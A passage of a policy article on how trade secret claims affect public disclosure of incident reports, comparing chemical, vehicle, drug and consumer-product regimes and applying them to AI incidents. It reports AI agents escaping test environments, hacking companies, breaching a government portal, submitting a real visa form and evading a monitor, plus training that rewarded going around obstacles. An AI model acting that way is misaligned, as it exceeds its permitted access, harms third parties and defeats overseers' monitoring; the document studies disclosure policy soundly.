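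The federal pesticide law partly answers that objection. Section 10(d), the disclosure provision that Monsanto challenged, gives the public access to the aims, methods, results and significance of tests on registered pesticides, and to information about the pesticides' effects on living things and the environment. A toxicologist can therefore check a study. EPA must still withhold manufacturing and quality-control processes and some details of the inactive ingredients, unless it finds that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. Another part of the law keeps rivals from using the data to win approval in other countries by forbidding EPA to knowingly give it to companies that sell pesticides abroad, and requesters must affirm that they don't work for one.

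Both laws depend on officials separating safety findings from recipes. That is fairly easy in a toxicity study, which presents its method and results in a conventional layout, but AI incident reports have no such layout yet. In the invented report, field 7 mixes a general finding about training with the scoring formula. A statute could still separate the two. TSCA does not protect a "general description of a process", and the sentence about training is such a description.

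TSCA also offers a way to handle the name of an unreleased model. A company that keeps a chemical's identity secret must supply a generic name that describes its structure as specifically as possible. Once EPA approves the claim, it assigns the chemical a unique identifier and attaches it to all the non-confidential information it holds on the chemical. Readers can then tell that several documents concern the same substance without knowing what it is. An AI regulator could do the same for models, so researchers could see when one unnamed model had caused several incidents.

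### How much did chemical companies over-claim?

For its first 40 years, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) let companies make most confidentiality claims without giving reasons. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported EPA's estimate that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95 per cent of the notices they filed before making a new chemical.

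The 95 per cent figure includes every notice with at least one confidential item, and a company about to launch a product probably does have something to hide from its rivals. The results of EPA's challenges are more informative. EPA challenged claims about 14 times a year, mainly over health and safety studies of chemicals in use, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged. EPA chose the claims it thought most doubtful, so the result can't be generalised to the rest, but it does suggest that companies were making claims they did not want to defend.

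A 1992 EPA study found extensive problems with inappropriate claims. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) later tracked down what appears to be the same study, by the contractor Hampshire Research Associates, and said it documented a "rampant rise" in illegitimate claims during the act's first decade.

EPA told GAO that it lacked the staff to challenge more claims. After an internal review in the early 1990s, it planned to have senior company officials certify claims and to make companies renew them later, but it dropped most of the plan. EPA generally couldn't share confidential data with state officials, although a study in Illinois had found that toxicity data helped the state decide which substances to include in its emergency plans. The study, done with the cooperation of EPA and the companies, also found possible violations of state rules.

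Industry representatives told GAO that they could accept having to renew secrecy claims, but only after a considerable time, such as five years or more. They could also accept sharing data with states that protected it, though companies had warned EPA that wider sharing could let secrets reach competitors.

### Reasons, review and a ten-year limit

In 2016, Congress adopted much of EPA's abandoned plan. A chemical company must now claim secrecy when it submits the information. It must state that it has taken reasonable steps to keep the information private, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that release would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals couldn't readily work out the information from the product. A company official must certify that this is true.

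The statement about competitive harm closely resembles the test that the Supreme Court removed from FOIA three years later in *Argus Leader*. Chemical companies still have to meet this requirement because Congress wrote it into TSCA.

Companies must also substantiate most secrecy claims. Congress exempted seven kinds of information from this requirement, including manufacturing processes, sales data, the names of suppliers and customers, and the identity of a chemical not yet on sale. For the rest, EPA has 90 days to review every claim that a chemical's identity is secret and at least a quarter of the other claims.

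By 1 April 2025, EPA had reached final decisions in 10,693 cases, according to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*.

| EPA's decision | Cases | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every claim it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| Approved some claims and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |
| Denied every claim it reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |

Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. EPA rejected at least part of companies' claims in almost 40% of the cases it decided, even though companies now had to give reasons and certify them. This is the best available measure of over-claiming in a system where officials check claims, but it is rough because the table doesn't distinguish companies that had no secret from those that had one but filled in the form badly.

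EPA also has not kept up with the work. It listed 17,364 cases as still under review, far more than it had decided. The true backlog is uncertain because the categories in EPA's table add up to about 35,000 cases, while the stated total is 25,027. EPA's tables show that the total rose by 1,948 cases in six months, while the number fully approved or fully denied rose by only 346. In a separate review of older claims to chemical identity, EPA extended its deadline by two years, to February 2026, and computer problems in 2024 delayed many of its final decisions. A claim stands until EPA rules on it, so the company loses nothing when a decision is late.

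Claims that need substantiation expire after ten years unless the company justifies an extension. The first reached that limit on 22 June 2026. EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration* says that a company must request an extension at least 30 days before the claim expires; otherwise, EPA may publish the information without further notice. A company can renew a claim any number of times but must justify it each time. When several companies claim the same chemical's identity as confidential, the ten years run from the first approved claim.

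The expiration process had an untidy start. In January, EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) announced that the agency was still building the software companies would need to apply for extensions. An early list of expiring claims had 294 entries, according to Anderson (2026), a regulatory specialist at the testing company UL Solutions, although companies had made thousands of claims in 2016. At the end of May, EPA was still working to remove filings that didn't belong on its lists. Companies also worry about losing control of their data. Mondaq's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* cites a lawsuit in which a court ordered EPA to hand over about 84 unredacted new-chemical notices, though under an order limiting who could see them.

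EPA must disclose information, even before the ten years are up, if it determines that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It may not consider the cost to the company. It normally gives the company 15 days' notice, but it can skip the notice if serious harm is imminent. Doctors and emergency responders can obtain secret information to treat people who have been exposed. When EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that the related secrecy claims have ended. The Trade Secrets Act prevents an agency that relies only on Exemption 4 from making these safety disclosures, but TSCA exempts the information from that act and sets its own penalties for wrongful disclosure.

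The number of claims would be much easier to manage for AI, because an agency that received several dozen reports a year could review every claim in them. The larger problem is expertise, since a state emergency office would have to hire or borrow people who can judge what a scoring formula is worth to a rival, while EPA already employs chemists who can judge whether a molecular structure reveals a process. Ten years is also too long for AI. The chemical industry suggested five years or more for products that may stay on the market for decades, but the formula in the invented report could be obsolete within two years.

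A warning can have no effect even when none of it is secret. TSCA requires companies to tell EPA when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk, which makes these notices the nearest chemical equivalent of an AI incident report. EPA automatically posts the non-confidential ones on a public website, as Bergeson and Hutton explain. But in October 2025, EPA announced that it had cleared an extensive backlog of these notices, reviewing more than 3,000 and sending over 900 of them to other parts of the agency (EPA, 2025). A report of an AI agent's escape could likewise sit unread, even if the developer filed it promptly and claimed no secrets.

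### NHTSA's decisions by category

NHTSA avoided a backlog of secrecy claims by ruling on whole categories of data at once. Congress required the agency's early-warning system in 2000, after it emerged that many people had died in crashes involving Firestone tires on Ford Explorers before NHTSA had enough information to open an investigation. Every quarter, the larger manufacturers report deaths and injuries, numbers of complaints and warranty claims, and production figures. They also submit many of their field reports, in which employees or fleet owners describe a problem with a vehicle.

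About 500 companies file this data regularly. If each had requested confidentiality every quarter, NHTSA would have received around 2,000 requests a year on top of its usual 450. The agency predicted in *Confidential Business Information* (2007) that it would be overwhelmed. Because NHTSA withholds information until it has ruled on a claim, the backlog would have delayed the release of even data that didn't qualify for confidentiality.

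NHTSA's rule makes most of the data confidential, including complaint and warranty figures, copies of field reports, and production figures for everything except light vehicles, whose figures were already public. The rule doesn't make reports of deaths, injuries and property damage confidential. The agency releases the death and injury reports, with vehicle identification numbers partly redacted, unless a manufacturer makes its own confidentiality claim.

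The evidence behind some of these decisions was much more specific than Tesla's letters. Truck makers, for instance, described a company considering whether to offer a gasoline engine in a diesel truck. With its rivals' production figures, the company could see how well their gasoline versions had sold each year and decide without taking the risk its rivals took.

Consumer groups objected to the blanket approach. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, argued that NHTSA could not lawfully decide confidentiality by category, though a trial court had ruled that it could. Quality Control Systems, a research firm, wanted NHTSA to presume disclosure if it used categories. NHTSA considered presumptions but rejected them because companies would still have had to write a letter every quarter.

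This saves work, but once NHTSA has declared field reports confidential, nobody checks whether a particular report contains anything a competitor could use. That report may still describe exactly how a part failed, much as fields 6 and 7 describe how a monitor and a training method failed.

Other parts of NHTSA's rules are better suited to AI. Plans for a future vehicle are presumed confidential only until the vehicle goes on sale, and an AI agency could treat the name of an unreleased model the same way. NHTSA can also reconsider a grant of confidentiality because time has passed, and can release confidential information about a possible defect if that would help it carry out the recall laws.

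Tire makers wanted more secrecy than the categories gave them. The 2000 law provides that no early-warning data "shall be disclosed pursuant to section 30167(b)" unless the Secretary of Transportation finds that disclosure would help carry out the rules on defects and recalls. The Rubber Manufacturers Association argued that this made all the data secret by statute and so covered by Exemption 3. Under that reading, the reports of deaths and injuries would also have been secret.

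The association lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Manufacturers Association* (2008). Section 30167(b) covers information that the agency must publish on its own initiative, and it expressly adds to FOIA's requirements, so a limit on disclosures under that section doesn't limit disclosures under FOIA. The association replied that the limit would then be pointless, since section 30167(b) already contained the same condition. The court doubted this and said it couldn't add words to the statute in any case. Public Citizen promptly requested all the early-warning data collected so far, but the Exemption 4 categories remained an obstacle because the court had not ruled on them.

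An AI reporting law could easily lead to the same dispute. If a clause limits only what an agency posts on its website, the agency may still have to release the reports under FOIA. A slightly broader clause could keep every report secret.

NHTSA could decide confidentiality by category because its data are uniform. Every maker of light vehicles reports on the same 18 systems and components, using the same electronic template each quarter. AI incident reports have a few fields like that, such as dates, the model's name and the type of harm. An agency could also decide in advance that alert thresholds are confidential. It could not sensibly do so for explanations of cause, because one might describe training in general terms while another includes the actual training tasks. NHTSA issued its reporting rule in July 2002, but a court sent back its first confidentiality rule because the agency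 hadn't given the public a proper chance to comment, and the final version came only in October 2007. An AI agency would do better to propose its reporting and confidentiality rules together.

### Adverse-event databases

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes far more of the information companies report about individual failures. Medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred, usually within 30 days. FDA puts most of these reports in a searchable public database called MAUDE, often with the manufacturer's account of what happened. It first deletes trade secrets, confidential commercial information, details that could identify patients, and the names of people who reported voluntarily. Under FDA's rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm.

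Drug companies have similar duties and must report reactions that are both serious and unexpected within a 15-day deadline. The public database for drugs has mainly offered coded details such as the product, the reaction and the outcome. People have generally had to request the written account, and FDA removes the names of patients and doctors before releasing it.

FDA makes medical device reports public by default, deleting information only when it has a reason to. Anyone can look up a brand of insulin pump and read reports of how it failed, but the database is much less useful for comparing brands. FDA warns that reports may be incomplete or wrong, and readers can't calculate failure rates without knowing how many pumps of each brand are in use. NHTSA, by contrast, keeps field reports confidential by default.

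A public database can also have gaps unrelated to trade secrets. For about two decades, FDA tried to save paperwork by letting some device makers report well-known problems in summaries, which went into a separate system the public couldn't search. Few people outside the agency knew how much this exception covered. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that more than a million incidents had gone into that system since 2016. FDA then ended the program and released records of more than five million events.

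FDA's system benefits from a standard form and from having sources other than manufacturers. The form has codes for each kind of problem, which let people search millions of reports. AI incident reporting has no agreed set of codes, but it can do without one for now because officials could read and edit a few dozen narratives by hand. Hospitals must report deaths linked to devices, and patients and doctors can report what they saw, so a manufacturer that leaves something out risks being contradicted. An AI incident inside a developer's own systems may have no second source.

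### When the manufacturer may object first

Consumer product law favours the company much more. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must contact a manufacturer before it publishes information from which the public could readily identify that company. The Commission sends a summary, normally at least 15 days ahead, and invites comments. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances and serves the purposes of the act. If the Commission rejects the company's objections, it must notify the company again, and the company can sue to stop publication.

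The rule is stricter for reports that companies must file about dangerous products. The Commission generally can't release these unless the company agrees or the Commission has filed a formal complaint, accepted a plan to fix the problem, or published a finding that public health and safety require faster disclosure.

Under section 6(b), a manufacturer can object that a report is unfair even if it contains no trade secret and competitors could learn nothing from it. The section therefore protects the kind of reputational interest that the D.C. Circuit refused to treat as "commercial" in the pentobarbital case.

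The Consumer Product Safety Act's disclosure procedure also applies to FOIA requests. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), a dispute over accident reports about television sets, the Commission argued that the procedure applied only when it decided on its own to publish something. The Supreme Court disagreed because the act covers the "public disclosure of any information". In the tire makers' case, the D.C. Circuit contrasted those words with a narrower clause.

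Manufacturers have a reasonable argument for such a rule. An accident report may be wrong about which product caused the harm, and a correction rarely reaches everyone who read the report. But people may keep using a dangerous product while the company and the Commission argue over the wording of a warning. The Commission can publish over a company's objection. In April 2021, it warned families with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after 39 incidents, including the death of a child. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, then recalled the machine less than three weeks later.

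Congress has since created a partial exception to section 6(b). A 2008 law set up a public database, exempt from the usual procedure, for reports from consumers, doctors and others. The Commission sends each report to the manufacturer and normally publishes it ten business days later, with the manufacturer's comments if it wants them included. The manufacturer can ask for corrections or claim that something is confidential. Reports that manufacturers file about their own products stay out of the database, so the public may see a customer's account of an accident but not the manufacturer's.

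A notice rule like section 6(b) works best when an agency can publish some useful information without naming a company. The Commission can warn about a type of ladder or toy that dozens of companies make. An AI agency could seldom do this because there are so few frontier developers, so a similar rule would apply to nearly everything it wanted to publish. A narrower rule could give the developer a few days to correct errors and identify trade secrets, but let the agency publish at once if other developers were running systems with the same weakness.

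## Do trade secret claims hide details that matter for safety?

AI regulators have barely begun to deal with companies' secrecy claims, which regulators of chemicals and cars have handled for decades. Scholars who think these claims endanger the public therefore draw mostly on examples from other industries. Defenders of secrecy mostly predict how companies would behave without it. Crash data and the accounts that AI developers published in 2026 help settle part of the dispute.

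### The case against secrecy

In 1941, FDA inspectors found deadly contamination in sulfathiazole, a best-selling antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Winthrop hid its manufacturing process from competitors. It had placed the tableting machines for two drugs side by side in one room, where workers could easily mix the drugs up. The FDA described this arrangement in a press release and later required manufacturing controls across the industry. *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten 2023) traces today's good manufacturing practice rules to that episode.

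The position of Winthrop's machines was part of a private production process and also a cause of the contamination. Similarly, the scoring formula in field 7 of the invented report is both a tool for making a model and a reason the agent escaped. But Winthrop had falsely told the FDA that only one lot of tablets was contaminated, so the agency's inspectors had to find the problem themselves. Publication helped other drug makers only because the inspectors had already found it.

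Withholding data can also lead directly to deaths. *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, an earlier article by Morten and the Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski, describes drug evidence that never reached doctors or patients because outside scientists could not see the data. An FDA official later estimated that tens of thousands of people died as a result. No known AI incident has caused comparable harm.

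Morten argues that officials withhold more than the law requires. Many officials believe that federal law always forbids them to publish trade secrets, and the Government Accountability Office stated in 2020 that it generally forbids this. He thinks most large regulators, including the FDA and NHTSA, can publish at least some trade secrets under the statutes they already administer, if they prepare properly. An AI agency would need similar authority from Congress.

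In *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, Kapczynski (2022) explains how trade secret claims grew so broad. Courts once treated trade secret law as rules for fair competition between businesses. As lawyers came to describe secrets as intellectual property, companies began to claim almost anything they kept private, and to use the claims against the public as well as rivals. Google claimed a data center's water and energy use as a trade secret. Airbag makers claimed their products' performance characteristics but lost in court. States spent more than a decade passing laws on the chemicals that gas companies inject into the ground, but when Kapczynski wrote, none required a company to identify a chemical it considered a trade secret.

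A trade secret claim is hard to disprove because the company holds the facts about what is secret and valuable in its business. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article first published in 2019, makes the same point about software. Nobody can tell whether code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and companies resist examination by arguing that it would destroy the secret. In one case, the supposedly proprietary code in a breathalyzer turned out to be mostly general algorithms.

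Kapczynski would let lawmakers make disclosure a condition of selling a product whenever the information helps show what the product is. She finds support in older Supreme Court decisions that later courts largely forgot. Her principle would cover a model on sale, but it fits the invented incident less well because the agent in that incident escaped during testing.

In *Secrecy and Unaccountability* (2022, first published in 2007), Levine takes a narrower position. He accepts trade secrecy in ordinary commerce but thinks companies should give it up when they provide public infrastructure. His best example is Diebold, which made voting machines. North Carolina law required vendors to show election officials how their machines worked. Diebold replied that some of the software belonged to other companies, sued the state, and eventually withdrew from the bidding. On this view, an AI agent that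 processes benefit claims for a government should be open to scrutiny, but a coding agent being tested in a private laboratory need not be. In a later talk, reported by Elon University, Levine also included public health and safety among the areas where trade secrecy arguably doesn't belong.

Writers on AI make these arguments too, but disagree about the remedy. *Into Uncharted Waters*, a paper on trade secrets and AI, argues that the law protects algorithms and training data too heavily and needs clear exceptions for purposes such as health and safety. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, expect such exceptions to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. They would rather have third parties help examine AI systems and appoint stewards to act for the public. An article in Lawfare adds that even legitimate redactions can leave a safety plan too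 obscure for the public to scrutinise. If so, catching companies that make false trade secret claims would not be enough to make these plans open to scrutiny.

### The case for protection

Levine cites a survey of 1,478 manufacturers in which secrecy ranked first or second in importance for protecting new products in 24 of 33 industries. An AI developer also has reason to rely on secrecy, since a rival that obtained the scoring formula in field 8 could use it immediately without paying for the failed experiments behind it. It is harder to say how much disclosure would reduce innovation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that economists have careful accounts of the costs and benefits of patents and copyright, but none as robust for trade secrets.

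The argument that secrecy encourages candour is older than FOIA. According to *More “Substantial Harm” Than Good* (Kirtley, Memmel and Anderson, 2020), the Justice Department warned Congress in 1963 that releasing private business data could discourage companies from cooperating with regulators. Congress never formally answered the warning, but a 1966 House report justified Exemption 4 on the ground that a citizen "must be able to confide in his Government". Even Varadarajan, a critic of the exemption's breadth, accepts that Congress meant it to encourage cooperation and that companies have legitimate secrets to protect.

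Officials may also be unable to tell a harmless description from a valuable one, and they can't take back a mistaken release. Morten concedes that excessive disclosure can hurt whole industries. These risks are a good reason to make a company explain which words are sensitive and why, but a weaker reason to accept its explanation, since officials who can't tell whether a description is valuable also can't check the company's claim that it is.

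Some details in incident reports would help attackers. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on how to report security incidents involving AI agents. The experts warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A regulator that held every developer's alert thresholds would be an obvious target, even if it never published them. The risk therefore affects what regulators should collect and how they should store it, as well as what they should release.

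There is also a constitutional argument for protecting trade secrets. A LawAI commentary calls trade secret provisions in AI laws a "safety valve" because they may weaken transparency but also make it less likely that a company can sue the government for taking its property.

### Do companies report more when the government keeps their secrets?

According to the candour argument, companies will file more reports, and include more detail in them, if the government protects their secrets. The first effect matters little where the law requires a report, although a company might find reasons to decide that an incident falls below the reporting threshold. The second is more plausible, because no statute can specify how much a developer should write about how it trained its model.

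Evidence from other industries doesn't clearly answer the question. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compared nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries along seven dimensions, including enforcement and the anonymity of the people who report. Trade secret protection is not one of the seven, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American pilots and air traffic controllers, combines different protections. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. NASA then puts many of the reports in a public database. Pilots evidently write candidly despite this, but they seldom have commercial secrets that a rival airline would want.

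Much of the reluctance to report seems to come from the fear of lawsuits that Hoefer describes. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour, a legal rule under which a company can't incur liability by taking part in the reporting scheme. Keeping trade secrets from the public would not give companies the same protection, because a prosecutor may still be able to obtain the report. A government that wants companies to be more candid about who ignored an alert would do better to limit how others can use that admission against them.

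Car makers' crash reports offer a rough test of whether companies need confidentiality to report honestly. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), he and Senator Blumenthal told NHTSA that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details as confidential business information. If publication made honest reporting impossible, we would expect the other manufacturers to have sought the same protection. But they may have kept their narratives short because they knew the public would read them. A better test would use NHTSA's unredacted copies to compare the length and accuracy of narratives filed with and without a confidentiality claim.

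Companies may mislead regulators even when their information is kept secret from the public. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares AI developers to banks that game regulators' stress tests, and suggests that developers may have considerable room to manipulate what they share. Winthrop misled the FDA about its contamination while its manufacturing process was still secret.

State reporting rules may soon provide better evidence. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, which keeps the whole report secret, and to New York, which might not. If secrecy makes companies more candid, the California reports should explain more. Only officials could compare the two, since nobody else can read California's copies, and New York's much shorter deadline will make the comparison less reliable.

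### What redactions hide in crash data

NHTSA's downloadable crash data shows how many crashes Tesla reported and when they happened. But the narratives of those crashes are removed, so readers can't tell whether the car failed to detect an obstacle, braked without reason or handed control back too late. Researchers would need that text to group crashes by cause or to notice that several cars had failed in the same way.

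Even without redactions, the data would have large gaps. The senators point out that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can use the data to calculate how often a system crashes per mile. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the figures for distance. The order also doesn't require companies to report near misses unless a crash follows. Former Tesla workers who labelled video from the cars described vehicles that nearly struck children. The senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage and reports of incidents that don't end in a crash, and to explain why it allows Tesla's redactions.

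Narrow redactions may do little harm. Health Canada, which regulates medicines, publishes clinical trial data after companies remove trade secrets and information that identifies patients. According to Morten, researchers used these redacted files to show that regulators in several countries had approved extended-release oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, without evaluating the risk of misuse and addiction. They could do this because the redactions left the safety evaluation in place, whereas Tesla's redactions remove the account of the failure.

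For AI agents, more of the useful evidence may be commercially sensitive. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that an agent can combine tools, data and other agents in ways that never arose during testing. To reconstruct an incident, an investigator may need the agent's permissions, what it read from and wrote to memory, its messages and a log of each tool it used. Their paper concerns attacks on agents, but they think the same description could also be used for incidents that an agent causes. They leave the trade-off between reproducing an incident and protecting intellectual property to further research.

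Most readers of incident reports don't want to reproduce the incident. A customer choosing a coding agent needs to know that the agent left its test environment and whether the developer fixed the problem. But the researchers who disputed OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in needed the transcripts. A rule that gives both groups the same information will either give customers more detail than they can use or give researchers too little.

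### What developers published on their own

AI developers disclosed much in 2026 that no law clearly required them to publish. Fortune reported that by mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic published one report on its models' break-outs during security tests and another on what it called unintended actions, including the visa applications. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted it there.

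That explanation helps other developers, who can now check what their agents do when a test page breaks, and it contains nothing that would help a rival train a better model. It resembles the general version of field 7, the sentence about what training rewarded. If companies are willing to publish such facts themselves, it is hard to believe that a government would seriously harm them by publishing the same kind of facts.

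But this evidence is biased because companies choose what to publish. They presumably pick the facts that harm them least, and they may leave out formulas and thresholds because they believe those are worth protecting. Some disclosures also came late or under pressure. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

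Voluntary publication can also weaken a company's later claim under Exemption 4 that it customarily keeps similar facts private. Suppose OpenAI reported a new incident to a federal agency and asked it to withhold the dates, the agent's route and the general cause. A requester could cite the 19 published cases to argue that OpenAI customarily discloses these kinds of facts. The cases would also make it harder for the agency to show foreseeable harm, because it would have to explain why this disclosure would hurt OpenAI when the earlier ones apparently had not.

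OpenAI could defend a claim that its incident reports are trade secrets in two reasonable ways, even though it has published details of past incidents. It could say that it reviews each incident before publishing anything, so its custom is to keep reports private until it decides otherwise. It could also argue that publishing a cause in general terms does not show how it treats other kinds of detail, such as a scoring formula. The second argument is stronger, because a company that has repeatedly published timelines will struggle to call the next one private but can still claim that its formulas are secret.

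The Tesla ruling gives developers an incentive to publish nothing, because doing so keeps their trade secret claims intact. A reporting law could reduce this incentive by providing that a voluntary account does not affect the confidentiality of details the company left out. It could also list the facts that the government will publish for every developer, so that a company gains no legal advantage by staying silent.

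### Missing information that nobody claimed as a secret

Trade secret claims can hide only what a company has put in a report, and a developer with no duty to report an incident can withhold the details without making a claim. In 2026, many incidents were never reported under American law. Fischer and Presta found that no agent break-out had clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois will essentially share.

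Other facts stayed hidden because companies were slow to notice or report incidents. Anthropic could neither disclose nor conceal its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police until it noticed the tip. OpenAI knew that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, but it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. California's exemption also keeps filed reports from the public, even when a company makes no trade secret claim.

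GovAI's September brief supports the view that these problems matter more at present. Its author, Zaheed Kara, observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had broken into, and government evaluators. He makes seven recommendations:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
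- require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports;
- make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

None of the seven recommendations concerns trade secrets. The first two would probably reveal more than any change to Exemption 4, because they would bring incidents like the Hugging Face break-in into the reporting system. The recommendation on tracing agents addresses cases where a victim doesn't know whose agent attacked it, which no disclosure rule can fix.

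But trade secrets would become more important if governments followed this advice. An independent investigator would ask for the training tasks and the monitor's settings, and a rule requiring developers to share lessons across the industry would give one developer's findings to its rivals. Both changes would give a developer that now has no reason to mention trade secrets a reason to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how leading developers use their 2025 information-sharing agreement were unclear, so the agreement gives little guidance.

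### Restricted access for vetted researchers

Under FOIA, an agency that releases a document to one requester must release it to anyone, without conditions, so it can't show the document to a safety researcher while hiding it from a competitor. Morten thinks this makes officials withhold anything with even slight commercial value. He proposes that agencies set up "bounded gardens", collections of company secrets that approved people can use on the agency's terms. He reasons that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from using a secret, and most journalists, academics and consumer groups don't want to compete with the company.

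To control access, an agency would ask applicants to describe their expertise, their purpose and how they would protect the data. It would make successful applicants sign an agreement that forbids commercial use and copying and requires them to report any danger they find. It could also keep the data on its own computers, where researchers could analyze the files but not download them. Sharing a secret under these limits would probably not end its legal protection as a trade secret, for the same reason that a company can license a secret to a business partner and still own it.

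Governments already share sensitive data with approved users. The National Institutes of Health shares medical research data this way, and Morten knew of no reported misuse. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, had approved about 40 institutions to use its claims data by September 2022. It can fine those that handle patients' information carelessly. Both programs mainly protect patients' privacy, so they are better evidence on whether the controls work than on whether companies will accept them.

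Canada's Food and Drugs Act lets Health Canada give unredacted trade secrets to people who want to protect health or public safety and have no commercial purpose. Health Canada normally requires them to keep the secrets confidential. Peter Doshi, a medical researcher, used this law to obtain data on the flu drug Tamiflu and on vaccines against human papillomavirus. He refused to agree to confidentiality, and Canada's Federal Court upheld both his access and his right to publish his analysis. His case shows the tradeoff in such access, because a researcher who finds a danger can't help the public much without describing the evidence, but describing all of it may reveal the secret.

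For the invented report, the agency could let researchers run the old scoring formula on new tasks inside its own computer system. They could test whether it rewards agents for going around obstacles and publish the result without revealing the formula. OpenAI did something similar when it gave transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, but it chose the reviewers and the transcripts itself, whereas under Morten's proposal the agency would choose. Such an arrangement is also close to what Keller and Aplin recommend, and it would give outsiders a better way to check the company's account.

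In practice, suitable people would be hard to find. Few researchers understand how frontier models are trained, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to. The agency would need conflict-of-interest rules, which would exclude some of the best-qualified applicants.

### Who should see each field?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)*, which the state's governor commissioned, accepts that transparency can expose trade secrets and vulnerabilities but argues that careful design can keep that exposure small. The table applies this idea to the invented report, starting from who needs the information. It assumes a new statute that can authorize each choice.

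| Field | Who needs it most | Secrecy claim | Suggested treatment | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dates | Regulator, affected people, public | Very weak | Publish by default | Plaintiffs could use the dates to show what the developer knew |
| 2. Model name and version | Customers, researchers | Weak once the model is on sale; fair before | Use a public code until release, then the name | With so few developers, readers may guess the name |
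| 3. What the agent did | Other developers, public | Weak for the outline; stronger for technical detail | Publish, but delay details of unrepaired flaws | Other possible victims stay uninformed during the delay |
| 4. Harm to others | Affected people, public, insurers | Very weak for the developer | Publish after consulting the injured company | The injured company may not want the attention |
| 5. Task instructions and software | Regulator, investigators | Strong, except for standard prompts | Restricted access for vetted researchers | The public must trust the researchers' reading |
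| 6. Monitoring | Regulator, other developers | Fair for settings; weak for the general gap | Warn developers at once; publish a summary after the repair | A warning could leak to attackers |
| 7. Suspected cause in training | Regulator, other developers, researchers | Strong for tasks and formula; weak for the general finding | Summary written by the agency, with restricted access to the rest | The agency could get the cause wrong |
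| 8. Corrective measures | Regulator, other developers, customers | Strong for formula; fair for thresholds; weak for the fact of repair | Publish a description; protect substantiated details for a limited time | A formula may still be valuable when protection ends |

Fear that lawsuits will discourage prompt reporting doesn't justify withholding dates, because lawmakers can adopt a safe harbour and still let the police in Philadelphia, or anyone else an agent has affected, see how long the developer took. The injured company in field 4 has a better case for secrecy because it did nothing wrong, and the agency can describe a two-day shutdown without explaining how the company connects its servers.

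A code would hide the developer of an unreleased model less well than EPA's codes hide the makers of chemicals, because thousands of companies make chemicals and far fewer develop AI models. The code would still show which incidents involved the same model, even if a journalist had guessed which company developed it.

The delay in publishing field 3 should depend on the repair. If other companies run the same faulty software, the agency can warn them privately before it publishes the flaw. It can do the same for the monitoring gap in field 6. The agency can tell other developers that a monitor ignored traffic to a download server without revealing any thresholds, and they can check their own systems that day. A private warning to dozens of companies may well leak, but without one they would all remain exposed until the first developer finished its repairs.

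If protection for field 8 expired after, say, two years, the developer would then have to explain why a formula should stay secret. Two years is arbitrary, and the developer's newest model will use some of these formulas by then, so the law should let developers renew protection if they give fresh reasons.

An agency's summary would do the most good in Field 7, but it could also do the most damage there. A short public account of what training rewarded would show every other developer which fault to look for. But if the agency only rewrote the developer's explanation, it would give official authority to an untested claim. Outside researchers disputed OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example. The agency should therefore publish a first summary quickly, mark the cause as provisional, and let researchers with access to the tasks and formula challenge it.
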